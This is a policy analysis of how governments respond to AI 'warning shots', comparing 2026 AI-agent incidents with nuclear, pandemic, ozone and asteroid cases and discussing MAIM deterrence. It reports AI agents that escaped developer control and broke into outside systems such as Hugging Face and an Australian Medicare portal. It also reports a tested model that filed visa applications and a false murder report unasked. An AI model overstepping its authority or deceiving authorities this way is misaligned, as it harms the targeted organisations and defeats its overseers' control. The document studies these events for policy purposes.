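A government could instead set conditions for selling AI in its own market. Stuart Harvey, the head of a data company, told ITPro that Britain should consider making transparency a condition of operating there. This would give Britain some leverage without American agreement, though a company might withhold its best models. British hospitals and businesses would then lose access to them, and the risk from models running abroad would remain.

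### Australia and the delay in reporting

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained access to an online portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government learned of this only after a delay, and a parliamentary inquiry followed. Unlike in most of the American cases, the victims of this control incident included a foreign government.

The delay resembles the Soviet silence after Chernobyl. In both cases, the people who might be harmed by an accident were not the ones best placed to know about it. The 1986 notification treaty addressed this problem between governments, but no such treaty requires an AI company to warn a foreign government that the company's agent has entered a public system.

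A reporting duty would impose a fairly light burden and would not require agreement on how dangerous AI is. It would still have to define an incident clearly, because a company may take weeks to discover what its agents did, and a reporting deadline is useless if the clock starts only when the company chooses to investigate. Reporting alone would not prevent another intrusion. Australia's kill-switch bill would go further, since it deals directly with AI systems.

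### The European Union's existing law

The European Union already had a binding law, the AI Act of 2024, which requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, protect their models against theft, and report serious incidents. These duties took effect in August 2025, but the European Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026, less than two weeks after OpenAI's disclosure. Since then it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order a developer to restrict or withdraw one, and fine companies up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

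The Commission asked for information about the incidents. Its AI Office then began its first checks under the act on 14 October because agents had escaped their developers' control, according to inshe.tv, a Ukrainian site summarising a report by the newspaper Zn.ua. These steps are stronger than the voluntary audits in the White House accord because they could lead to orders and fines. The incidents gave the Commission a reason to use powers that lawmakers had created two years earlier, but they did not produce a new law.

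The act also may not cover an agent that enters a computer system and leaves without causing much harm. It defines a serious incident as one involving death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, severe disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights. A voluntary code from 2025 explicitly covers serious cybersecurity breaches involving developers' models, which developers should report within five days.

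Meanwhile, the EU relaxed other parts of the act. It postponed duties for "high-risk" uses, such as software that selects job applicants, to December 2027, and duties for AI built into regulated products to August 2028. Lawmakers had agreed on this before most of the agent incidents became known, so it was not a response to them, and the duties on general-purpose models stayed in place. A critic could still fairly say that Europe was loosening AI regulation just as evidence of danger grew.

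In November an attack also hit the Commission's own systems, so the Commission, like the British government, had to defend itself as well as supervise AI. Its powers over developers would help only if it could trace an attack to a particular model. If the attackers had used an open-weight model, no company could cut off their access to it.

### New laws elsewhere

inshe.tv describes an avalanche of laws, bills and lawsuits in September and October, and says that the American, European, Chinese, South Korean and British governments began urgently passing strict laws. Besides Hugging Face, it blames a test in which an Anthropic model submitted 20 visa applications to the US State Department and sent police a false report of a murder, though nobody had asked it to.

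This account exaggerates the effect of the incidents, because the European checks rest on the 2024 act, Britain's cyber bill dates from 2025, and South Korea's main AI law took effect in January 2026.

Italy's new penalties for unsafe AI also stem from an earlier law, which in September 2025 told the government to write new criminal offences and rules on the burden of proof within twelve months. Their timing in autumn 2026 probably owes more to that deadline than to Hugging Face. According to inshe.tv, companies that fail to ensure an AI system's safety and human oversight now face penalties of up to five years in prison, or eight if they endanger national security. A court will also presume that the AI caused the victim's harm unless the company proves otherwise. These would be among the strictest rules for AI companies anywhere.

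Financial regulators focused instead on the banks and other firms that use AI agents. inshe.tv reports that the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators from the major economies, adopted 12 rules for AI agents in finance, including a requirement for human approval before a risky transaction. Britain's financial regulator is preparing rules that would give each agent a defined identity and limits on what it may do. These measures would not stop an agent from escaping during a developer's tests, but they could limit the damage from one that a bank had given access to customers' money.

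### China and the channel to Washington

China was preparing a comprehensive AI law before the summer's incidents. inshe.tv reports that it afterwards restricted exports of 23 AI technologies, including agents, and demanded that companies develop AI without putting citizens out of work. Neither measure would make an agent less likely to exceed its instructions. Export limits may keep a dangerous technology from spreading, but they also protect a national advantage, so they are weak evidence that Beijing took the incidents as a warning about controlling AI.

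The more relevant step came in September 2026, when the United States and China announced a channel for discussing AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI, with another exchange due by November. It is unclear whether that exchange took place. The earlier record is discouraging. American and Chinese officials first met on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but the promised dialogue did not become regular.

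A working channel could be useful even if the two governments agree on nothing else. In RAND's exercise, suspicion of China pushed the American players towards war. A quick message could reduce the risk of that mistake if Washington believed it. Like the 1963 hotline, though, the channel would not limit what either side builds.

### Developers or possible targets

The table below shows who has to act under the main measures outside the United States.

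| Measure | Who has to act | Status |
|---|---|---|
| British money for AISI | Government testers, with developers' cooperation | Announced October 2026 |
| British money for cyber defence and biosecurity | Possible targets and health agencies | Announced October 2026 |
| British departmental reviews | Possible targets | Ordered November 2026 |
| British cyber security bill | Possible targets and their suppliers | Proposed |
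| Manchester Compact | Developers and governments | Proposed |
| Australian kill-switch bill | Developers | Proposed |
| EU checks on general-purpose models | Developers | Under way, with binding powers |
| Italian penalties | AI companies | Reported as adopted |
| US-China incident channel | Governments | Announced September 2026 |

Britain can order its own departments to improve their security, but AISI sees unreleased models largely because American companies let it. After an attack by an unknown person, improving the targets' security was also the easiest response to justify. The EU had less need to rely on companies' goodwill because it had passed a law before the incidents and could enforce it across a large market.

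## Deterrence and small actors in AI

Kidd also asked whether a frightening demonstration leads by default to deterrence programmes, and whether it gives small actors disproportionate power. Nuclear deterrence came to depend on each side's ability to strike back after an attack, whereas the best-known proposal for AI deterrence depends on threatening to wreck a rival's project before it succeeds.

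### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang made this proposal in *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025). Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation. Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang then ran Scale AI, which supplied training data to AI companies. The three expect that a state with sole control of superintelligence (AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks) could dominate every other state, perhaps even nuclear powers. Rivals would therefore sabotage the project before it got that far, and if every government expected this, none would gain by racing ahead. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. They predict it and also recommend that governments make it more stable.

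For MAIM to work, a state must know roughly how far its rival's AI project has got and have some way to stop it. The rival must believe that the state would carry out its threat despite the risk of retaliation, and both must share an idea of what would provoke an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that spying and sabotage are feasible today because the most advanced AI needs data centres so large and hot that companies can't easily put them underground, and because security at most AI companies is lax. They suggest that the trigger for an attack should be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human involvement.

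A state could act in steps, from mild to severe:

1. Spy on the rival's project.
2. Sabotage it covertly, for example by having an insider tamper with the training data.
3. Openly launch a cyberattack on data centres or their power supply.
4. Destroy data centres with missiles or other weapons.
5. Threaten or attack targets that have nothing to do with AI.

The early steps give the rival a chance to back down. Hendrycks and colleagues also want governments to build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and to allow inspections that could distinguish a bid for superintelligence from an ordinary online service.

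### When sabotage pays

An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on good information. State B fears that State A's project will let A dominate B, which B counts as a loss of 100. A cyberattack has a 50 percent chance of preventing this, but it adds 10 to B's expected loss whether or not it works, mainly because A might retaliate. If *p* is the chance that A will succeed if B doesn't attack, B's expected loss is 100*p* if it waits and 50*p* + 10 if it attacks, so attacking is better when *p* is above 20 percent.

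| Chance that A succeeds if left alone | B's expected loss if it waits | B's expected loss if it attacks | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | 12.5 | Wait |
| 20% | 20 | 20 | No difference |
| 40% | 40 | 30 | Attack |

Suppose B's spies see A stockpiling chips and put the chance at 40 percent, but A is only building a cloud computing service and the real chance is 5 percent. B attacks, and its expected loss is 7.5 higher than if it had waited. Waiting when it should have attacked would raise B's expected loss by 10.

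A can also make an attack less worthwhile for B. If A protects its data centres well enough to cut the chance of successful sabotage to 20 percent, B should attack only when *p* is above 50 percent. If A instead threatens harsher retaliation and raises B's cost from 10 to 30, the threshold becomes 60 percent.

Nuclear deterrence has a firmer basis. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calculates how large a prize would justify a nuclear first strike:

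(*I* + (1 − π)*D*) / π

Here π is the chance of destroying the enemy's weapons before it can use them, *D* is the damage from retaliation, and *I* is the cost of acting. With invented values of 10 for *I* and 1,000 for *D*, a strike with a 90 percent chance of disarming the enemy is justified if the prize is worth more than about 122. At a 10 percent chance, the threshold rises to 9,100. Submarines and buried missiles keep π low, so a first strike almost never makes sense. According to the paper, an AI race has no such safeguard, because the winner would be too powerful for anyone to retaliate.

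Delaney points out in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* that even an early superintelligence would struggle to disable every nuclear weapon, since governments can keep their launch systems off the internet. Dozens of warheads might survive, in which case losing the AI race would be less disastrous than MAIM assumes, and states would have less reason to risk a war over it.

### What critics say

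Much AI progress is invisible from outside. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that governments can count chips and data centres but may miss a better algorithm. His example is R1, a model the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. It cost considerably less to develop than leading American models and surprised senior officials in Washington.

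Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that inspections would help. This is true, but it doesn't explain how states would get the inspections. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that the reasoning is circular. The threat of sabotage is supposed to make rivals accept inspection, but a state can't credibly threaten to punish what it can't see without inspectors.

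Sabotage may also delay a project without stopping it. A developer whose training run fails can go back to a saved copy, and a government can rebuild a data centre. Abecassis notes that even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises he had seen, American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's projects but never stopped them.

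If a state can only threaten to delay a rival's AI project, a determined rival may continue. In a related objection that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, Iskander Rehman and two colleagues at RAND argue that a state loses its project whether it halts the work or someone sabotages it, so it might as well carry on and hope. A stronger threat would have to include targets beyond the project, which makes war more likely. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if companies became very good at resisting cyberattacks and other sabotage, missiles would be the only threat left.

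Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop a project. A state that expects sabotage has to spend money on protection instead of research, and refusing all negotiation would reveal its intentions. They want to give governments some years to agree on something more stable. That goal is reasonable but much more modest than "mutual assured" implies.

AI progress also gives rivals no obvious moment to act, unlike a missile launch, which is unmistakable. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, expect a "salami slicing problem", in which each small advance seems too minor to justify an attack. For example, the share of Anthropic's research that its model led grew quickly during 2026, but there was no obvious moment for a rival to intervene.

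Hendrycks and Khoja reply that vague limits can still deter, because no rival wants to find out exactly where the line is. American generals, for example, have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure might bring a nuclear response. But few people currently see training an AI model as an attack, whereas everyone agrees that blacking out a country is one. Abecassis would set the limit much earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering them in large data centres. Other governments could monitor these activities more easily, but the limit would also hold back a lot of harmless AI.

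The threat to escalate might be hard to believe. A Chinese missile strike on an American data centre could start a nuclear war, and Wildeford and Delaney suggest that China's leaders might prefer to risk American dominance instead. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) notes that experts differ dramatically on how likely such a preventive war is, with Hendrycks and his co-authors at the high end and a RAND group led by Zachary Burdette at the low end.

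Delaney roughly estimated the chance that the whole argument holds, assuming the United States is in the lead. He gave a 70 percent chance that China would expect American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, he gave a 60 percent chance that China would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and then a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down. The chance of all three is about 25 percent. This result is sensitive to small changes, since raising each estimate by ten percentage points gives 39 percent and lowering each by ten gives 15 percent.

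Other researchers would rather reduce the fear that makes sabotage attractive. Patell and Guest suggest ways for the United States to show that it would not use powerful AI to destroy another government, such as training its models to respect other countries' sovereignty. They concede that promises made now may carry little weight once one country is far stronger than the rest. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends making the United States resilient enough to cope with a rival's advances, so that it has less need to attack first. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* favours combining restraint with resilience.

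### Which way a warning shot pushes

A RAND report treats the choice to race as a trade-off between the perceived benefit of being first and the perceived risks, which include losing control of the AI. A warning shot could change either. An accident makes AI look dangerous to everyone, including its builders, while an impressive military or cyber operation makes it look worth having.

Game theory supports the same conclusion. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China in a prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but each country does better by sabotaging the other, whatever its rival does. Adding powerful new weapons to the model worsens the rivalry, while adding risks that threaten both countries can make cooperation worthwhile. The model shows which beliefs matter, but it can't be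 used to predict what officials will believe after a real event.

Displays of AI capability have tended to encourage countries to race. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat one of the world's best players of the board game Go. Two professors who had advised the Chinese government told the *New York Times* that the match was a kind of Sputnik moment, and in July 2017 China published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, President Trump called it a wake-up call for American industry and urged companies to focus on winning. Neither event hurt anyone, so they don't show how governments would respond to a display that killed people.

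AI can even look humane on the battlefield. Ukraine's General Staff credits robots with reducing casualties among its own troops by up to 30 percent, and other armies are more likely to adopt such robots than to campaign against them.

An accident doesn't always lead governments to cooperate. If China saw an American company lose control of its AI, it might press for joint limits, or it might decide it had to sabotage the company's next project. A loss of control could also look like deliberate sabotage. Ten days passed between the start of the attack on Hugging Face and OpenAI's announcement that its own agents were responsible. If the agents had broken into a Chinese military network, the Chinese government would have had to decide during those ten days whether the US government had ordered the attack. The American players in RAND's exercise faced a similar decision about China.

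The United States and China announced a channel for discussing AI incidents in September 2026, but Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* reports that on 29 September Trump said he did not want to work with President Xi on governing the technology.

Two American measures from 2026 come closest to a crash programme. One is a national security memorandum that Trump issued in June, two months after Anthropic announced Mythos. According to the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat, he told the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt the most advanced AI faster, and called for highly secure computing facilities and supply chains that would keep working during a conflict. The memorandum predates the disclosure of the agent break-ins, so they can't have prompted it, though Mythos may have. Its security measures would make American AI harder to sabotage,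 whereas MAIM relies on both sides staying vulnerable.

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force after the break-ins. Its charter includes a review of how the government learns about hacks and other AI incidents. But Trump said its job was to ensure that America "continues to lead the World" in AI, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. Jay Clayton, the intelligence director who heads the force, told the *Wall Street Journal* that "the risk of not being first is high."

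Neither measure sets up a deterrence programme, and neither appears to cite an accident as a reason to go faster. The American government was already trying to stay ahead. In November 2025 Trump had launched the Genesis Mission, a plan to speed up science with AI, and compared its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project. The incidents of 2026 therefore provide little evidence that a warning shot triggers such programmes by default. But a secret programme would not appear in the public record, just as Stalin's edict of August 1945 stayed secret for decades.

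### Copying a model and enriching uranium

A country that has built one nuclear bomb has to produce more material for the next. The International Atomic Energy Agency counts 25 kilograms of uranium-235, in highly enriched form, as roughly enough for one bomb, and enriching uranium takes a large plant. Training an advanced AI model is also expensive, but the result is a file of numbers, called weights, that anyone who has it can copy. DeepSeek's R1 takes up about 700 gigabytes and fits on an ordinary hard drive.

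Hendrycks and colleagues compare advanced chips to uranium, because governments can count and track both. The comparison works well for training new models, which takes thousands of chips, but less well for running an existing one, because a single rented server can run a large model for tens of dollars an hour. An operation with hundreds of agents would need many more servers. Chip controls can therefore limit the size of an attack, but they can't take back a model someone has already downloaded.

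Small actors can get a model by stealing it or by waiting for a company to release an open-weight one. Preventing theft conflicts with MAIM. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) explains that security would have to be strong enough to keep out criminals and terrorists but weak enough for rival governments to watch and sabotage the project. This may be possible, since major powers have much better hackers than most criminals do. But a weakness left open for governments may also let in criminals and terrorists, and AI is making skilled hacking easier.

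Anyone can download an open-weight model, so nobody needs to steal one. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models took about three months on average to match the best closed models. In 2024 it had put the lag at about a year, using a different method. Britain's AI Security Institute put it at four to eight months in December 2025.

These estimates may be out of date, and they measure general ability rather than hacking. If the lag in hacking is also four to eight months, and the length of cyber tasks AI can complete keeps doubling about every five months, open-weight models could complete tasks a third to just over half as long as those the best closed models can. The true gap may be larger, because companies keep some models from the public and developers sometimes tune models to do well on the tests used to compare them.

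Nuclear weapons took decades to reach a few small states, whereas a small group may be able to download something close to the best AI within a year. Larger actors would still have newer models and far more computing power, so the group would not become anything like as powerful as North Korea. The lag also gives defenders time to find and fix weaknesses before attackers have equally good tools, but many organisations will not use that time well. Britain's cyber defence agency found that attackers using AI were mostly exploiting familiar flaws. In biology, a model can supply knowledge more easily than the practical laboratory skill that Aum Shinrikyo lacked.

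Deterrence is least useful against small actors. A threat to retaliate means little to someone who expects to stay anonymous, and a week after the attack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, the government had not named a suspect. MAIM could even give weaker states new leverage. Cutting a data centre's cables is much cheaper than building a rival one, and Delaney thinks Russia may have more reason than China to attack American AI projects because it can't compete with them.

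## What the cases share and where they differ

The table below answers the five questions from the first section for each of the main cases.

| Event | What happened | What was ready | Response within weeks | Law and money after about five years | Who gained power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima, 1945 | One bomb wrecked a city | Private memos on international control, a small Soviet bomb project | Stalin expanded the project | No international control, more bombs | The great powers |
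| Castle Bravo test, 1954 | Fallout reached islanders and a fishing crew | Little | Calls for a halt, but tests continued | Talks and a temporary halt, no treaty | Campaigners against testing |
| Cuba, 1962 | Near miss | Draft test ban | Soviet missiles withdrawn | Hotline, partial test ban, larger arsenals | The two superpowers |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Partial meltdown, negligible radiation | An auditor's list of weaknesses | Presidential commission | Stricter federal rules, industry inspections | Regulators and industry inspectors |
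| Chernobyl, 1986 | Explosion, fallout across Europe | IAEA guidelines on warnings and help | Soviet proposal for a warning system | Two treaties, modified Soviet reactors, closures in Italy | The IAEA |
| Fukushima, 2011 | Three meltdowns after a tsunami | Germany's phase-out law of 2002 | Germany shut its oldest reactors | Stricter Japanese rules, German closures | Japan's new regulator |
| Anthrax letters, 2001 | Five deaths | Biodefence programme | Limits on who may hold pathogens | More than $5 billion a year, registered laboratories | Biodefence laboratories and vaccine makers |
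| COVID-19, 2020 | More than 20 million deaths | Vaccine research, an agency to buy vaccines | Huge relief laws | Small rises in preparedness budgets, a treaty not in force | Vaccine makers, later critics of health agencies |
| AI agents, 2026 | Agents broke into outside organisations | State laws, the EU's AI Act, draft federal bills | More bills, European inquiries | Unknown until about 2031 | Too early to say |

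### What went with preventive rules

The next table leaves out the AI incidents. Its last two columns show whether, within about five years, binding rules were in force that made some repeat of the harm less likely. The other columns show five things that might have helped.

| Event | Clear cause | Serious harm in several countries | Proposal ready | Institution ready | Cost fell on few | Binding national rules | Binding international rules |
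|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Castle Bravo | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Cuba | Yes | Threatened | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | Yes |
| Three Mile Island | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Chernobyl | Yes | Yes | For warnings | Yes | Mostly | Yes | No |
| Fukushima | Yes | No | In Germany | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Anthrax letters | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
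| COVID-19 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, for research limits | Very narrow until 2025 | No |

A proposal was at least partly ready before all five events that led to binding preventive rules. Chernobyl and Fukushima fit this pattern only loosely, because the proposals before Chernobyl concerned warnings, and before Fukushima Germany had a proposal but Japan did not. Hiroshima and Castle Bravo, the two events with no proposal ready, led to no such rules within five years. By the time a detailed plan for controlling the bomb appeared in 1946, Stalin had been expanding his own bomb project for seven months. COVID-19 shows that having a proposal isn't enough, because the American government had already paused gain-of-function funding in 2014 and could have done so again in 2020.

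Institutions and prior proposals existed in almost the same cases, so the table can't show which mattered more. The two tend to occur together because bodies like the IAEA employ people who write proposals between crises.

Harm that crosses borders helps to explain treaties, but it is not associated with national rules. Three Mile Island, Fukushima and the anthrax letters each did nearly all their harm in one country and led to binding rules there. A government can regulate its own reactors and laboratories without other governments' agreement.

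Governments sometimes acted before they knew the full cause. Congress tightened the rules on pathogens years before the FBI named a suspect in the 2001 letter attacks, because everyone knew that the letters contained anthrax. People disagreed about whether research had caused the COVID-19 pandemic, which made it much harder to agree on restricting research.

The burden of prevention fell on a small group in nearly every case, so that alone explains little about why the cases differ. Who was in the group mattered more. Reactor owners and laboratories had to obey a regulator, whereas after Hiroshima and Castle Bravo the governments making the decisions would themselves have had to give something up. Frontier AI companies resemble the reactor owners in this respect, which is a reason for some optimism about national rules. But the American government wants its companies to stay ahead of China's,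 so it would bear part of the burden of restraining them.

### Ozone and asteroids

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs, gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. The chemical industry resisted regulation for about ten years. Then in 1985 the British Antarctic Survey reported severe thinning over Antarctica every spring. Its scientists had at first suspected their instruments, and according to Third Bit's *Lessons from Ozone* (2026), NASA's satellites had recorded the thinning for years while software flagged the readings as errors. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol two years after the survey's report. The UN Environment Programme had already set up a framework for negotiations, and the chemical company DuPont came to support regulation because it had developed profitable substitutes.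 Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* (2024) describes how the protocol combined binding commitments and regular reporting with incentives and penalties. Countries have since phased out 98 percent of ozone-depleting substances compared with 1990.

Ozone depletion may have been an unusually easy problem. On Dlal's EA Forum page, one commenter pointed out that few factories made the ozone-depleting gases and that companies could easily replace them. Someone replied that countries still had to decide jointly, and that only a handful of companies build frontier AI. Frontier AI development is indeed concentrated, but those companies have no substitute for more capable AI comparable to the one DuPont could sell for CFCs.

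The asteroid budget is a very different case. On 15 February 2013 a meteor 18 metres across exploded near the Russian city of Chelyabinsk with the force of 30 atomic bombs and injured more than 1,000 people. NASA's budget for finding dangerous asteroids rose from $20.5 million in fiscal 2013 to $40.5 million in 2014 and $157 million in 2019. But the White House had settled on the 2014 increase before the explosion, largely because NASA needed to find a small asteroid for astronauts to visit, according to *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000%* (Dreier, 2019). Much of the later growth paid for DART, a test of deflecting an asteroid. Congress began funding DART before NASA formally proposed it, and Dreier thinks it did so because the project gave work to a laboratory in Maryland. UN-sponsored talks on an international warning network were also nearly finished when the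 meteor arrived, according to SciTechDaily.

The increase has left some odd gaps. NASA set up a planetary defence office in 2016, but the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025) found only one full-time civil servant overseeing it. Congress had told NASA to find 90 percent of near-Earth objects at least 140 metres wide by 2020, but by April 2025 NASA had found about 45 percent. NASA's *FY 2026 Budget Technical Supplement* (2025) planned $304.2 million for planetary defence, including $266.3 million for one space telescope, NEO Surveyor. Once most of the telescope is paid for, the planned total drops to about $81 million a year. Congress still supports the telescope, and a House bill for 2027 would give it at least $283.7 million (SpacePolicyOnline's *House Appropriators Reject Deep Cuts to NASA in FY2027*).

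The Chelyabinsk meteor arrived during an increase that had other causes, so comparing only the years before and after it would make it look like a warning shot that worked. The discovery of the ozone hole, by contrast, probably did speed up a treaty that people had spent years preparing.

### Five conditions for an international agreement

The Option Space compared Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, ozone and COVID-19, and concluded that a warning shot is more likely to lead to an international agreement under five conditions:

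1. An institution with technical expertise and diplomatic standing already exists.
2. The evidence of what caused the harm is clear.
3. The harm crosses borders and directly affects several countries.
4. Governments' interests are close enough to overcome their rivalries.
5. A technical or political solution is ready to use.

Chernobyl and ozone met all five, and both led to treaties. Three Mile Island harmed no other country and led to no treaty. COVID-19 caused harm everywhere and the WHO already existed, but governments disagreed about the virus's origin and about sharing vaccines, and the resulting treaty is still not in force.

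Hiroshima and the test ban are a fairer check on the conditions, which were not drawn from them. In 1945 the cause was clear but the other conditions were missing, and the talks failed. The 1963 test ban is a partial exception, because no agency like the IAEA drafted it. Three governments that already had a text settled the details in under two weeks. An institution may matter less when only a few countries have to agree, as could be the case with frontier AI.

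The fourth condition, that governments' interests are close, is the hardest to use in a forecast because it is easiest to see after they have signed an agreement. Gorbachev's proposal for a warning system in May 1986 gave some evidence in advance, but in 1946 both superpowers had also said they wanted international control. The conditions also cover any kind of agreement, whether or not it reduces the danger. Chernobyl met all five, but the two treaties that quickly followed did nothing to make reactors safer.

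The AI incidents of 2026 met few of these conditions. OpenAI soon identified its agents as the cause of the Hugging Face attack, and the victims of other break-ins included a foreign government. But the break-ins did little harm abroad, AI has no counterpart to the IAEA, and the United States and China remain rivals. The conditions would therefore predict the outcome so far, a channel for talks but no treaty.

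### Seven tests for an AI warning shot

The essay *Warning shots for AI existential risk* sets a stricter standard. It lists seven tests an event would have to pass to bring about effective action, and applies them to events that people often propose as future warning shots. An eighth requirement is that a policy response be available, but the essay doesn't grade events on this because availability depends little on the event. The table summarises the essay's discussion.

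| Test | AI-assisted pandemic | Military uses of AI | AI-assisted attack on infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely to happen | Plausible | Already happening | Likely |
| Timely, while governments can still act | Doubtful, because the disease might overwhelm them | Probably | Probably |
| Visceral, so that people notice | Yes | Armed robots would be, but secrecy hides much else | Yes, if it disrupts daily life |
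| Sudden | Yes | Mostly gradual | Doubtful, because people get used to attacks |
| Unexpected | Yes | Only if abilities jump | Only if the harm or AI's role is surprising |
| Attributed to AI | Doubtful | Doubtful, because people may blame robot makers or the police | Yes |
| Backlash against AI development | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely |

The essay explains why investigators might never connect a pandemic with AI. A virus designed with AI's help might look no different from a natural one. The best evidence would be the attacker's conversations with an AI model, but the company may keep these only if its filters flagged them as dangerous, and filters that failed to stop the attacker might also have failed to flag them. The company might also prefer to hide the misuse. A careful attacker could split the work among several accounts or avoid monitored models.

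Military AI has caused little alarm because armed forces have adopted it gradually, much of the work is secret, and commanders see the benefits. The American military's Maven Smart System has an estimated 80,000 users. AI image analysis made targeting ten times faster, and language models then made it another five times faster.

Two earlier cyberattacks show what makes an attack visceral. In 2015 hackers cut the power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, but the attack made little lasting impression outside the security community. In 2021 criminals attacked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, which then shut its pipeline. Drivers queued for petrol and the White House got involved, even though the hackers never touched the pipeline's controls.

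None of the three kinds of event looks likely to produce a backlash, because AI would be part of the remedy in each. *If Anyone Builds It* suggests that AI companies might respond to an AI-assisted bioweapon by saying that the real danger was AI in the wrong hands, and that they must be free to build better defences quickly. It also argues that an AI clumsy enough to cause a survivable disaster would be much less capable than the superintelligence it warns about, so people could easily treat the two as separate problems.

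Past cases support some of these tests better than others. They show that an event doesn't have to be visceral or sudden to bring about change. The ozone hole grew over years and nobody could see or feel it, yet it led to the most successful treaty discussed here. Three Mile Island did hardly any physical harm but still changed how American reactors operate.

The backlash test fits the cases better. After Three Mile Island and the ozone hole, people turned against a technology or the companies behind it, and preventive rules followed. The anthrax letters turned people against an attacker, and most of the money went to defence. The events of 2026 have followed the same pattern so far. Britain responded to an attack by unknown people by protecting possible targets, while American legislators responded to control incidents with bills aimed at developers. The essay leaves AI systems that escape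 human control for later research, so its pessimistic verdicts may not apply to the kind of event that has prompted the most preventive proposals, although none of the American bills has become law.

### The objection that these are the wrong cases

In August 2026 the AI researcher David Krueger argued in *Warning Shots: A Theory* that people who expect governments to wait for a disaster are comparing AI to the wrong past cases. In most of those cases, politicians could wait without clearly risking their own lives. AI could kill them along with everyone else, perhaps with no smaller disaster first. Krueger thinks that leaders who understood this would take the risk as seriously as a possible war with a rival. He believes most of them haven't paid attention, and that smaller incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face, or public statements by experts, could change that.

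Krueger's best comparison is nuclear weapons, and the history supports half of his argument. Governments understood the bomb before anyone had exploded one, but they first used that understanding to build bombs. Krueger writes that after the war both superpowers at least claimed to want complete nuclear disarmament and disagreed only about the details. The talks failed over those details, which included who would disarm first and who could inspect whom.

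Personal danger to leaders has had mixed effects. The anthrax letters were addressed to two senators, among others, and Congress provided money within months, mostly for defence. COVID-19 put Boris Johnson in intensive care and Donald Trump in hospital, but their governments still concentrated on the emergency rather than on preventing another pandemic.

AI differs from the bomb in a way that helps Krueger's case. A country's nuclear weapons mainly threaten its enemies, whereas an AI that nobody controls could also destroy the country that built it. A leader who believed this would have a reason to fear their own project. But *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* uses a mathematical model to argue that even this fear might not slow a race.

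An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose winning the race is worth 100 to a country and losing is worth nothing. Whoever wins, there is a 10 percent chance of a disaster that harms both countries equally.

| Cost of a disaster | Winner expects | Loser expects | Advantage of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 80 | −20 | 100 |
| 2,000 | −100 | −200 | 100 |

A warning shot that raises the estimated cost of a disaster from 200 to 2,000 makes both outcomes much worse but leaves the advantage of winning over losing at 100. If each country also thinks its rival's AI is twice as likely to cause a disaster as its own, that advantage rises from 120 to 300, so the warning shot speeds up the race. The paper concludes that a warning shot would work only if it changed what countries or companies stood to gain, such as through new liability rules.

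The example assumes that someone will win. If both countries could stop and check that the other had stopped, each would expect zero, which is better than either outcome in the second row. Fear could then lead leaders to an agreement, but only if they could verify it. Verification was also the main difficulty in 1946.

One commenter on Krueger's post doubted that most people would work out the danger for themselves, because strong beliefs usually change after a vivid experience. The commenter added that the experience need not be real, and suggested fictional scenarios and films. There is some precedent. In 1983 President Reagan watched *The Day After*, a television film about nuclear war, and wrote in his diary that it had left him "greatly depressed". Another commenter agreed with Krueger and thought the 2028 presidential primaries could be crucial.

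Readers of the EA Forum copy of Nate Soares's essay had made a similar point in 2022. One said that a government's response depends partly on whether decision-makers are themselves in danger, and mentioned Y2K, the fault that might have made computers misread dates from the year 2000. Governments and companies repaired their systems before any disaster, but Y2K had a fixed deadline and a known repair. A reply quoted Eliezer Yudkowsky, the co-founder of Soares's institute, on a further difference between AI and nuclear bombs. He compared AI to a bomb that produces "streams of gold" up to some unknown point and then ignites the atmosphere, which real nuclear bombs never did.

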